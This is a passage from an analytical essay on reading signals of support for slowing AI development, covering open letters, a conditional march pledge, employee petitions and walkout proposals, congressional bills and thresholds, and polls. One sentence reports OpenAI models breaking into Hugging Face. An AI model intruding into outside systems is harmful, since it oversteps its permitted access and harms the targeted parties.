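Ten thousand more signatures from groups already on the list mainly show that the organisers reached more people like their existing supporters. A signature from a group that had seemed hostile is new information, because it shows that someone in that group finds the statement acceptable. Others in the group who were willing to sign, but not to go first, may then sign too.

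Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, and they risked more than most signers by publicly asking for a ban on what their employers are trying to build. A ban is a bigger request than the one in *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026.

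However, organisers often recruit for variety. Bannon, Beck and Rice were among the initial signatories, and outsiders don't know how many other prominent people the institute asked or how many refused. If other conservatives began to sign without an invitation, that would be better evidence that support was spreading among conservatives.

A varied list of signatories can also mean that the wording suits people with different aims. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. They want to keep humans in charge of AI, which is a broader aim than slowing its development.

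*The MisAnthropic Statement*, from the time of Anthropic's stock-market listing, is an extreme case of people with opposing goals signing the same letter. Its signers include Nate Soares, who wants to stop the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. They agree that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", but Verdon's signature does not mean that accelerationists are warming to a slowdown.

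### The march pledge

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has asked supporters for something closer to a personal threshold, a pledge to march in Washington, DC, for an international treaty banning superintelligence, but only if 100,000 people make the same pledge. The terms appear in *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the total reaches 100,000, the organisers will schedule the march and aim to give at least a month's notice, unless an emergency caused the total to reach that number. If the total falls short, they will put their effort into other strategies.

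By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1 percent of the number required. In August, MIRI was still asking for pledges on the same condition. When the total was 711, the designer of the pledge page wrote in *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March* that passing 1,000 might make people think the march could really happen and lead more and more people to pledge. The total had only just passed 1,000 by the end of May, so there was no sign of this acceleration yet.

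An ordinary signature doesn't show how many others must join before the signer will act. Someone who sincerely makes the march pledge shows that their threshold for marching is 100,000 or less. The pledge is an attempt to measure F(100,000), where F(x) is, as before, the number who would join if everyone expected x to join. The total so far is only a lower bound, because most potential marchers have probably never heard of the pledge.

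A single number also leaves most of the curve hidden. Someone who would march with 50 others makes the same pledge as someone who needs all 100,000. In the discussion of the designer's post, one reader was willing to fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but probably not for one of 10,000, while another thought the organisers should start with 10,000. If everyone who pledged also stated the smallest crowd they would join, the organisers could draw the curve. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

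| Expected size of the march | People willing to come |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 7,000 |
| 50,000 | 45,000 |
| 100,000 | 130,000 |

If people expected a march to draw 10,000, only 7,000 would come, and even fewer once people lowered their expectations. If they expected 100,000, more than that would come. The threshold is between 50,000 and 100,000, and the organisers would know this before anyone had booked a flight.

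The real pledge is easy to make, since it requires an email address and no deposit. One reader pointed out that even with 30 days' notice, fewer than half of all dates would be feasible. The designer expected most people who pledged to make something like a good-faith effort to attend. Turnout could therefore fall well short of the number of pledges. But the page's claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence probably deters some people who would join a march with a milder message.

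The counts on the pledge page also roughly measure how much commitment puts people off. By the end of May, 1,896 people had signed up to be notified about the march, at least 840 more than had pledged to attend. The *Statement on Superintelligence* had about 127 signatures for every march pledge, but that comparison is much less useful because the statement reached a far larger audience and its signers didn't have to consider travelling to Washington.

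## Reading petitions by AI company employees

If enough employees of frontier developers stopped working, development would slow whatever their executives wanted. Employees also risk more than most people who sign open letters, since their employer can fire them or hold back a promotion. Observers know roughly how many people each company employs, so they can estimate what share signed.

A company can't easily replace its best researchers, but this may change. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code, according to Axios. The more research AI can do, the less a company loses when its researchers walk out, so employee petitions could become less effective as more employees want to sign them.

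In 2022, SpaceX employees circulated an internal letter asking managers to distance the company from its chief executive, Elon Musk. SpaceX fired a number of the people involved, according to *SpaceX has reportedly fired the employees behind the letter* (Hetzner, 2022). Space Today reports that the letter's web page had about 3,000 visitors and that 404 people signed, about one for every seven visitors. Many others told the organisers that they would sign if they could afford to lose their jobs. This is preference falsification as Kuran described it, and nobody knows how many people it affected.

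Staff at xAI were conspicuously missing from the employees' statement of July 2026, according to thezvi. They may disagree with the statement, or they may be afraid to sign because SpaceX, which now owns xAI, fired employees in 2022 over an open letter criticizing Elon Musk. Their absence is therefore weak evidence of what they think.

### What the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

Most signers of *Pacing the Frontier* risked much less than the SpaceX employees. On the day the statement appeared, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both officially endorsed it. An Anthropic engineer who signed was therefore agreeing with the chief executive. Altman said OpenAI had also helped shape the statement's wording.

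The signers asked only that the US government back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not say when development should slow or by how much, and none of them promised to do anything if the government refused, so the petition provides no direct evidence of any signer's personal threshold.

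People with quite different views could accept this wording, and each counts as one signature. Dean Ball, who had objected to the call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He doesn't know whether slowing down will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development".

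The seniority of the signers is more informative than their number. Signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, as well as Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed too. By September, *Pacing the Frontier* also listed Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. People in such positions can argue for a slowdown when their companies decide whether to adopt one. After signing, Pachocki took a bigger step in November by proposing shared limits on capability.

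### How many signed, and how many hid their names

The launch list of *Pacing the Frontier*, from 28 July, had 1,134 signers, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 were anonymous. Anonymous signers still appeared with their employer, so we can count them by company:

| Company | Signers | Anonymous | Anonymous share | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | 9.6% |
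| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | 3.2% to 7.3% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | Below 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | Unknown |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% | Unknown |

The estimates in the last column are rough. Most use staff numbers that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn on launch day and that thezvi reproduces: 5,567 for Anthropic, 10,473 for OpenAI and 10,219 for Google DeepMind. LinkedIn's figure for OpenAI may be much too high. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the company had about 4,500 employees and planned to grow to about 8,000, and the upper estimate uses the 4,500 figure. Some of the Google signers work in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, so the share of DeepMind's staff who signed must be lower than 1.9 percent.

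Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees did not sign a statement that their chief executive had signed and their company had endorsed. Some of them probably disagreed with it, and others may never have seen it or may avoid petitions on principle. The headcounts also include sales and support staff, who have little influence on the pace of research. The share of researchers who signed would be more useful, but nobody has published it.

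Overall, 24 percent of signers withheld their names. This share is a rough indicator of preference falsification, but it misses everyone who agreed with the petition and was too nervous to sign. It also includes people who had nothing to fear from their employer. Most of the anonymous signers at Anthropic were probably in this group, and they may have wanted to avoid online abuse or calls from reporters.

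Pressure can also inflate support. Some Anthropic employees may have signed because their bosses had. Employees who sign anonymously get no public credit for it, so their signatures are, if anything, more likely to be sincere than named ones.

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their own leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that about half of the first 450 signers were anonymous. Almost 400 of those 450 worked at Google, so the anonymous share among Google's signers was probably close to 50 percent in February, compared with 35 percent in July. Fortune (2026) put the later total at nearly 900 signers. In late 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees sent their chief executive a letter warning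 that the company's use of AI would damage democracy and jobs. According to Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*, the signers were unnamed.

Employees seem to sign anonymously more often when a petition criticises their employer or asks it to give something up, though three letters are too few to establish this. If the pattern holds, and only a tenth of signers were anonymous on a petition demanding that their own company stop a training run, the fear of speaking out would have fallen considerably.

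### Why the later growth says little

The number of signers rose by about a fifth after launch day:

| Date | Signers | New signers per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 1,134 | |
| 30 July | 1,293 | 80 |
| 2 August | 1,324 | 10 |
| 19 September | 1,386 | 1.3 |

Notebookcheck recorded the 30 July count and Willison the 2 August count. The organisers had gathered most of the names before they published the statement, so the decline in new signatures only resembles that of a typical public petition. Stan notes that Bloomberg first reported the statement while it was circulating among employees. By the end of launch day, the statement had 82 percent of the names it would have in September.

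If there was a cascade, it happened during that private phase. An engineer who was unsure in early July might have signed after hearing that Pachocki had, and a whole team might have followed. The organisers could check this if they recorded when each person signed and where they worked. Outsiders can see only the timing of the later signatures, added after most of the willing employees had already joined.

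The heads of the leading companies publicly endorsed pacing on 12 September, but no wave of new signatures followed. At most 62 people signed in the seven weeks that include the week after the endorsements. However, anybody who was waiting for permission from company leaders had probably already received it in July.

### Two petitions that changed a company's decision

In the spring of 2018, Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About 4,000 people signed, roughly 5 percent of the 85,000 employees of Google's parent company. The letter contained no explicit threat, but about a dozen people resigned in protest, and managers had to wonder how many more would follow. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the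 contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

A small minority of employees succeeded because their demand was easy for Google to meet. The Maven contract was worth very little to the company, while a reputation for military work could have made it harder to recruit in a field where talented people were scarce. The victory was also limited, because the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors and Google dropped its promise about weapons in 2025. If employees forced one AI developer to slow down alone, its rivals could likewise carry on with the work.

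OpenAI's employees made a far bigger demand in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman on a Friday, and by Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. About 700 people eventually signed, or 91 percent of the 770 employees reported by The Information. Even Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

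Several things made this threat believable. Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone, so employees would have lost fairly little by leaving, and OpenAI would have been nearly worthless without them. The four directors could also grant the demand themselves within hours. Employees also stood to lose a planned sale of their shares if the company collapsed. They usually have a financial reason to oppose a slowdown, however, because they own shares whose value depends on rapid progress.

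Here are the three petitions side by side:

| Petition | Share of staff | Who could grant the request | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | About 5% | Google's managers | Resignations, not stated in the letter |
| OpenAI, 2023 | About 91% | Four directors | Mass departure to Microsoft |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | About 2% to 10% at the three main companies | The US government, working with others | None |

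The share of employees a petition needs depends on how much its demand would cost the company. Halting frontier training would cost a developer far more than giving up the Maven contract cost Google, so employees who wanted a halt would probably need a share closer to the 91 percent of OpenAI staff who signed in 2023. OpenAI has since grown so much that 91 percent would now be at least 4,000 people. They would also need somewhere to go, and joining a rival that was still racing would make little sense for people who had left to slow the race.

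### The conditional walkout

A forum post from May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposes a petition that would carry a real threat. Each signer would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier developer made the same promise. Signers could take leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. The suggested developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

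Signers of a conditional petition would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the organisers would keep the names secret unless the condition was met. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, with the companies labelled only as A, B, C. Nobody would have to go first in public, and observers could watch the totals approach a known threshold. That would make the totals a much better indicator than anything in *Pacing the Frontier*.

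The proposal leaves N and K open. Before collecting any pledges, the organisers would survey employees to find out which values they could accept, and the answers would trace the curve F for each company and each length of walkout. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers who answer as follows (the numbers are invented):

| N in the pledge | Would sign if K is 1 month | Would sign if K is 6 months |
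|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 5 |
| 200 | 260 | 40 |
| 500 | 410 | 120 |

For a one-month walkout, a pledge with N set at 200 would succeed, because 260 people would sign it. At 50 it would fail, because few researchers want to walk out in such a small group. At 500 it would also fail, because only 410 would sign. Organisers who guessed N could easily choose 50 or 500 and wrongly conclude that researchers were unwilling. A six-month walkout would fail at all three values.

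The same N would then have to work at every company on the list, so the least willing workforce would decide the outcome. If nobody at xAI dared to sign, the pledge could never take effect, however many people signed elsewhere. Dropping xAI from the list is possible for a short walkout but harder for a long one. A commenter estimated that the developers they trusted least, including xAI, were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need their employees too. A larger K therefore requires more companies to take part, while fewer people are willing to sign.

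The practical obstacles are serious. A company could fire people who walked out, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. This could affect many researchers, since about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad, though some have since become citizens or permanent residents. Employees of Chinese developers might also face consequences from their government. A single leak of names could end the project, yet the organisers would have to confirm, without alerting the employer, that each signer worked at a frontier developer, and the post offers no risk-free way to check a work email address.

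The author argues that a failed pledge would also be useful, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and that the industry can't regulate itself. Forecasters should be wary of this reasoning, because a pledge that attracted few people might mean that researchers don't want a slowdown, that they feared a leak, or that N was wrong. Telling these explanations apart would require a survey with separate questions about each.

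### What employees tell reporters

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) describes opinions that go well beyond the July statement. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some employees think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

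In these conversations, people probably shared opinions they would not express under their own names, which avoids part of the problem of preference falsification. But people who talk to a reporter about safety are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies. Even if all two dozen had been employees, they would be only about one in 650 of the combined staff on LinkedIn, and Mills does not report how many others agreed.

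A person who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may still not want a slowdown. Some insiders would keep the strongest models inside the companies, where the models could continue to speed up research. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

In companies this large, a reporter could probably find two dozen worried people whether or not a coalition was near its threshold, so finding them is weak evidence that one is, with a likelihood ratio only a little above 1. The employees' distrust of executives is more interesting. In July, employees and executives signed the same request to the government. If employees now addressed a demand to the executives, signing would be riskier, and we would learn more from how many signed.

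Researchers could measure private opinion better with a list experiment, a survey method for sensitive questions. Half of the employees would receive four harmless statements, and the other half would receive the same four plus "my company should stop training more capable models". Each person would report only how many statements they agreed with. If the averages were 1.9 and 2.2, the difference of 0.3 would mean that about 30 percent of employees agreed with the extra statement, yet almost nobody would have revealed their own view. But with 1,000 respondents, the margin of error would be around 12 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 18 to 42 percent.

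## Reading bills, co-sponsors and legislators' statements

A federal law could slow all American developers at once. It would remove most of the antitrust risk of slowing down together, and the longer waiting period that Anthropic supports depends on such a law. Legislators are also easier to study than companies. The House of Representatives has 435 voting members and the Senate has 100, most of their important votes are public, and the rules of Congress set how many votes each step needs. But members co-sponsor bills all the time and risk very little by doing so, which makes their support hard to judge.

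### What a co-sponsor promises

A co-sponsor formally adds his or her name to a colleague's bill. Co-sponsors aren't bound to support the bill, and can later vote against it, withdraw their names or never mention it again. In the Senate, joining takes one line in the Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings, noting that the senator "was added as a cosponsor".

Political scientists disagree about why members co-sponsor bills. One view is that they do it to take a position that pleases voters and campaign groups, whether or not the bill advances. In *Dynamics of Cosponsorship* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Keith Krehbiel studied when House members joined bills and concluded that the timing fit better with members sending a message to each other. Few legislators have time to read most bills, so they learn about a bill from the colleagues who have joined it. If Kessler and Krehbiel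 are right, a co-sponsor list can behave like Granovetter's crowd, with each name bringing in others. But members may be much more willing to co-sponsor a bill than to vote for it against the wishes of party leaders.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most ambitious AI bill of 2026, a ban on superintelligence, clearly at least partly to take a public position. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that the bill's backers saw it as a priority for potential presidential candidates as well as for Congress. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said. A sponsor who wants candidates to talk about a ban can succeed even if the bill never gets a vote, so the bill's introduction doesn't show that anyone expected it to pass.

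### What co-sponsor counts predict

Nearly all bills fail. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, members introduced about 16,000 bills and 274 became law, less than 2 percent, although parts of some others passed inside larger bills. Members of the present Congress had already introduced about as many by the time Sanders and Casar introduced theirs. Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, a campaign letter to Congress, gives that bill's numbers as H.R. 10538 and S. 5493. Each chamber numbers its own bills roughly in order, so the two numbers add up to about 16,000 bills.

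Rick Wilson and Cheryl Young, in *Cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (1997), found that co-sponsors made little difference to whether a bill passed. Any help they gave came early, when committees decide which bills to consider. Glen Krutz studied that stage in *Issues and Institutions* (2005) and found that a bill does better if its sponsor belongs to the majority party or sits on the committee that receives it. Laurel Harbridge-Yong, Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman, in *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (2023), found that members who attract co-sponsors from the other party get more of their bills through. This suggests looking at who the co-sponsors are before counting them. Part of the effect may be that members of both parties join mild bills, which would have passed more easily anyway.

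A bill can have enough co-sponsors to pass the House years before it becomes law. The Social Security Fairness Act, which raised benefits for some retired public employees, had about 300 co-sponsors in the Congress of 2021 and 2022, more than two thirds of the House, but the House did not vote on it. In the next Congress it had about 330, and supporters still needed a special petition to force a vote. The House then passed it by 327 to 75, and it became law in January 2025.

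The AI bills of 2026 fit this picture, though a few cases are limited evidence. AIP's *Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans’ Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards* lists 35 Democratic co-sponsors and no Republicans for a House bill to repeal an executive order on national AI policy. The only action it records is the bill's introduction in March. Democratic opposition to a Republican president's order was expected, and Republicans controlled the committees.

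The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is a small test of whether senior co-sponsors matter more than others. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI, with fines of at least a million dollars a day for violations. In March 2026 it gained a co-sponsor in the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, who chaired a subcommittee of the committee holding the bill. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that the bill might now have enough influence behind it for the committee to take it up, unless industry opposition stopped it. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, she was the only one of the committee's 28 members to co-sponsor the bill, which had not moved since the Senate referred it there in September 2025. Solender's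 *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, which sponsors rarely need to do when a vote is coming.

Bills with narrower aims have gone further. In the spring, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously passed the GUARD Act, which concerns age checks for users, though PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026) noted that nobody had yet scheduled a full Senate vote. In January the Senate passed a bill that lets victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people responsible, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Both bills protect identifiable victims, but neither would slow a frontier developer, so they should not be counted as progress towards a slowdown.

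The number of AI bills is an even weaker sign of how close the coalition is to its threshold than the number of co-sponsors. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens in both houses, including some meant to help the industry grow. Legislators introduce many of them in response to the news. Two days after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A dramatic accident will lead to bills like this whether or not Congress is close to passing one.

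### The thresholds in the rules of Congress

Four written thresholds matter most for an AI bill.

| Step | What it needs | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| House discharge petition | 218 signatures | Forces a vote on a bill that a committee is sitting on |
| House consensus calendar | 290 co-sponsors | Puts a bill in line for a vote without the committee's approval |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 votes | Lets the Senate hold its final vote |
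| Overriding a veto | Two thirds of those voting in each house (290 and 67 if everyone votes) | Makes a bill law without the president |

A signature on a discharge petition is much stronger evidence of a legislator's commitment than co-sponsorship. The majority party's leaders normally decide what the House votes on, so a member of that party who signs is publicly defying them. The signature also has no effect until 217 others have signed, so the petition works much like the agreements that take effect only when enough participants join.

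Crossing one of these thresholds can start a cascade. In November 2025 a petition to force a House vote on releasing the government's files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein reached the 218 signatures it needed, only four of them from Republicans. President Trump had opposed the effort but dropped his opposition shortly before the vote, and the House passed the bill 427 to 1. More than 200 Republicans who had not signed the petition voted for the bill. A day before the last signature, someone counting Republican signers would have seen almost no support in the party.

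In 2025 Republicans tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* describes how the Republican senator Ted Cruz tried to save the provision through a compromise with Blackburn, which he said could have "passed easily" if she had not backed out. The Senate, Cruz included, then voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. If he was right about the compromise, one senator's change of mind turned an easy win into a lopsided defeat. The 99 votes are therefore weak evidence of how many senators would resist the AI industry on a measure whose result was in doubt.

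### How far the superintelligence ban has to go

Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and stop development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

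The bill's definitions are broad. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans. A developer's lawyers could reasonably worry that models already on sale meet one of these descriptions, so an executive or legislator who supports pacing could consistently oppose this bill.

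Congress.gov lists each co-sponsor's party and date of joining. The number of co-sponsors can change on any day Congress meets, so the table below gives the two extremes. The third column counts only the lead sponsor in each house, so each co-sponsor who would also vote for the bill reduces the number of votes still needed by one. The last column shows how many more votes would be needed if all 215 Democrats elected to the House in 2024 and all 47 senators who sit with the Democrats supported the bill.

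| Threshold | Needed | Still missing with only the lead sponsor | Republicans needed if every Democrat joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge petition | 218 | 217 | 3 |
| Consensus calendar | 290 | 290 | 76 |
| Ending Senate debate | 60 | 59 | 13 |
| House veto override | 290 | 289 | 75 |
| Senate veto override | 67 | 66 | 20 |

(The consensus calendar figures are one higher because a lead sponsor is not a co-sponsor.)

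The last column is far too optimistic. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has just under 100 members. Even if all of them signed a discharge petition, it would be about 120 signatures short. Other Democrats prefer weaker measures. Common Dreams reported that around the same time, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced an AI agent bill with voluntary guidelines. Ro Khanna, a progressive from California, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

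The reaction of outside groups was also discouraging. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had called for a deal between Trump and China's president to end the "reckless competition" over AI. If someone with those views won't endorse a ban, its sponsors will probably struggle to persuade legislators who are less worried. But employees of leading AI companies did endorse it under their own names, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind. They asked for much more than the employees' statement in July did, and no chief executive signed with them. The Associated Press report mentions only "a number" of them, so we can't work out what share of employees endorsed the ban.

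Most of the routes in the table were also closing. House rules close the consensus calendar after 30 September in an election year, and the bill appeared a week before that date. A discharge petition can't begin until a committee has had the bill for 30 days on which the House meets, and Congress was about to leave for the elections. The bill would have had almost no chance of passing in 2026 even with far more co-sponsors.

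President Trump would almost certainly veto this bill, though he might sign a mild one, especially if the industry wanted it. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he has resisted calls for more government oversight. In his first term, Congress overrode one of his ten vetoes, on an annual defence bill with long-standing support in both parties. If a bill reaches a president in the last days before Congress adjourns, he can also block it by not signing it, and Congress then gets no override vote.

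### One senator's objection

On 29 September the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that Warner would keep trying, and that the Senate passed two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency.

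The attempt showed only that one senator opposed passing Warner's bill in this way, so a forecaster should barely change an estimate because of it. The bill could have had 60 supporters or 20. If each of the 100 senators had only a 1 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objects would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so even a bill that popular would fail nearly two times in three. A recorded vote, even a losing one, would have been much better evidence of the bill's support.

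Cruz was negotiating an AI bill of his own with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. Sources cited in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) called it the only option with a chance of passing before 2027. A few days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft of what appears to be the same bill. That draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

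This draft had no co-sponsors because nobody had introduced it, but it had the support of Thune, who controls the Senate's schedule, and Cruz, who chairs the committee that would handle it. For a forecaster in September, their support mattered more than the 35 names on the House bill.

A day after reporting momentum, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, were unsure whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election. A forecaster who had reacted to each report would have raised the probability of a law and lowered it again within three weeks. One disagreement can end private negotiations between a few powerful people, just as it can end a coalition of a few companies. In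 both cases, outsiders usually learn about it afterwards.

Even if this draft passed, it might not slow anything. A power to block unsafe models affects the pace of development only when officials use it, and developers could keep training models that the government had not yet let them release. The power alone would not produce the numerical limits and postponed training runs or releases that the second model question requires. People who want a slowdown might also oppose the draft because it would override state laws, so the draft's supporters and the supporters of a slowdown are not the same coalition.

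### The reset in January 2027

All unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them under new numbers and sign up every co-sponsor again, so co-sponsor counts will fall to zero even if no legislator has changed their mind. A careless observer could mistake this reset for a collapse in support in January, and the new sign-ups for a surge in February.

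Comparing the bills at the same number of days after introduction avoids this. If the ban had 30 House co-sponsors after 60 days in 2026 (an invented figure) and its successor has 60 after 60 days in 2027, support has probably grown. If most of the 60 are newly elected members who replaced co-sponsors, support has grown less than it seems. The most useful new co-sponsors to see would be Republicans, committee chairs and members who declined to co-sponsor the first bill.

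Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and this changes what several of the indicators mean. Their leaders will be able to bring an AI bill to the House floor themselves, so the absence of a discharge petition will no longer suggest that a bill is stuck. Committee hearings will also be easier to get, and therefore weaker evidence. Ending debate in the Senate will still take 60 votes, and overriding a veto will still take two thirds of each house. If Democrats held 55 Senate seats and 240 House seats, for example, and all voted together, they would need 5 Republican senators to end debate, and 12 Republican senators and 50 Republican House members to override a veto. The main indicator in 2027 is therefore the number of Republicans willing to vote against the president, which can't be inferred from the number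 of Democratic co-sponsors.

### Statements without a vote

On 3 September, the lead sponsors of AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They told frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, negotiated jointly and open to checks by third parties. They called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe.

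The five signers have done more than most legislators, since they got laws passed. But in their statement they ask companies to act and promise nothing themselves. They set no deadline and don't threaten a state law if developers refuse. They explain that AI is probably advancing faster than governments can respond, which is a reason to appeal to companies directly but also an admission that legislation may come too late. People who had already sponsored AI safety laws were the most likely legislators in the country to sign, so their signatures are little evidence of what their colleagues think. If a committee chair in one of the three states backed a bill to limit the pace of training, that would be much stronger evidence.

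The statement might help developers that fear looking like a cartel, since they can point to elected officials who asked them to cooperate. This gives them little legal protection, because five legislators can't stop a state attorney general from suing.

Also in September, some people called for the House to stay in session to deal with AI instead of leaving to campaign. A member loses nothing by joining such a call when the leadership sets the calendar and will probably ignore it. By 1 October, Warner expected Congress to be away until after the election on 3 November. If members of the majority had voted against adjourning, they would have shown they were willing to give up campaign time and annoy their leaders over AI.

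In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI publishes a list of parliamentarians who support binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The list passed 100 names in December 2025, about 7 percent of the more than 1,400 members of the two houses of Parliament. ControlAI recruits by meeting members individually, so the total can rise just because its staff hold more meetings. The share of members who sign after a meeting would be better evidence of support, particularly if it rose over time.

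A British government with a majority also decides most of what becomes law, so 100 backbenchers and members of the unelected House of Lords have little power unless ministers agree with them. Ministers are expected to support government policy in public or resign. If serving ministers began to add their names, either the government would have changed its policy or some of them would be prepared to lose their jobs over it.

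## Reading polls and the weight voters give to AI

Legislators care what their voters think, and by autumn 2026 most Americans polled said AI was developing too fast. How useful this is to a forecaster depends on what the pollsters asked. A poll can measure which side people take, how much the issue matters to them (its salience), or what they think other people believe.

Polls on which side people take are the least useful. Most Americans already wanted slower or more cautious AI development in 2025, before the heads of the leading companies had called for pacing, so finding the same majority a year later has a likelihood ratio near 1. Salience, the weight voters give to AI, is more useful because it affects whether legislators lose votes by doing nothing. Beliefs about how many others will join matter because people whose support is conditional act on the number they expect, which is the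 x in F(x).

### Support for slowing down

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation, ran one of the best recent polls. It interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

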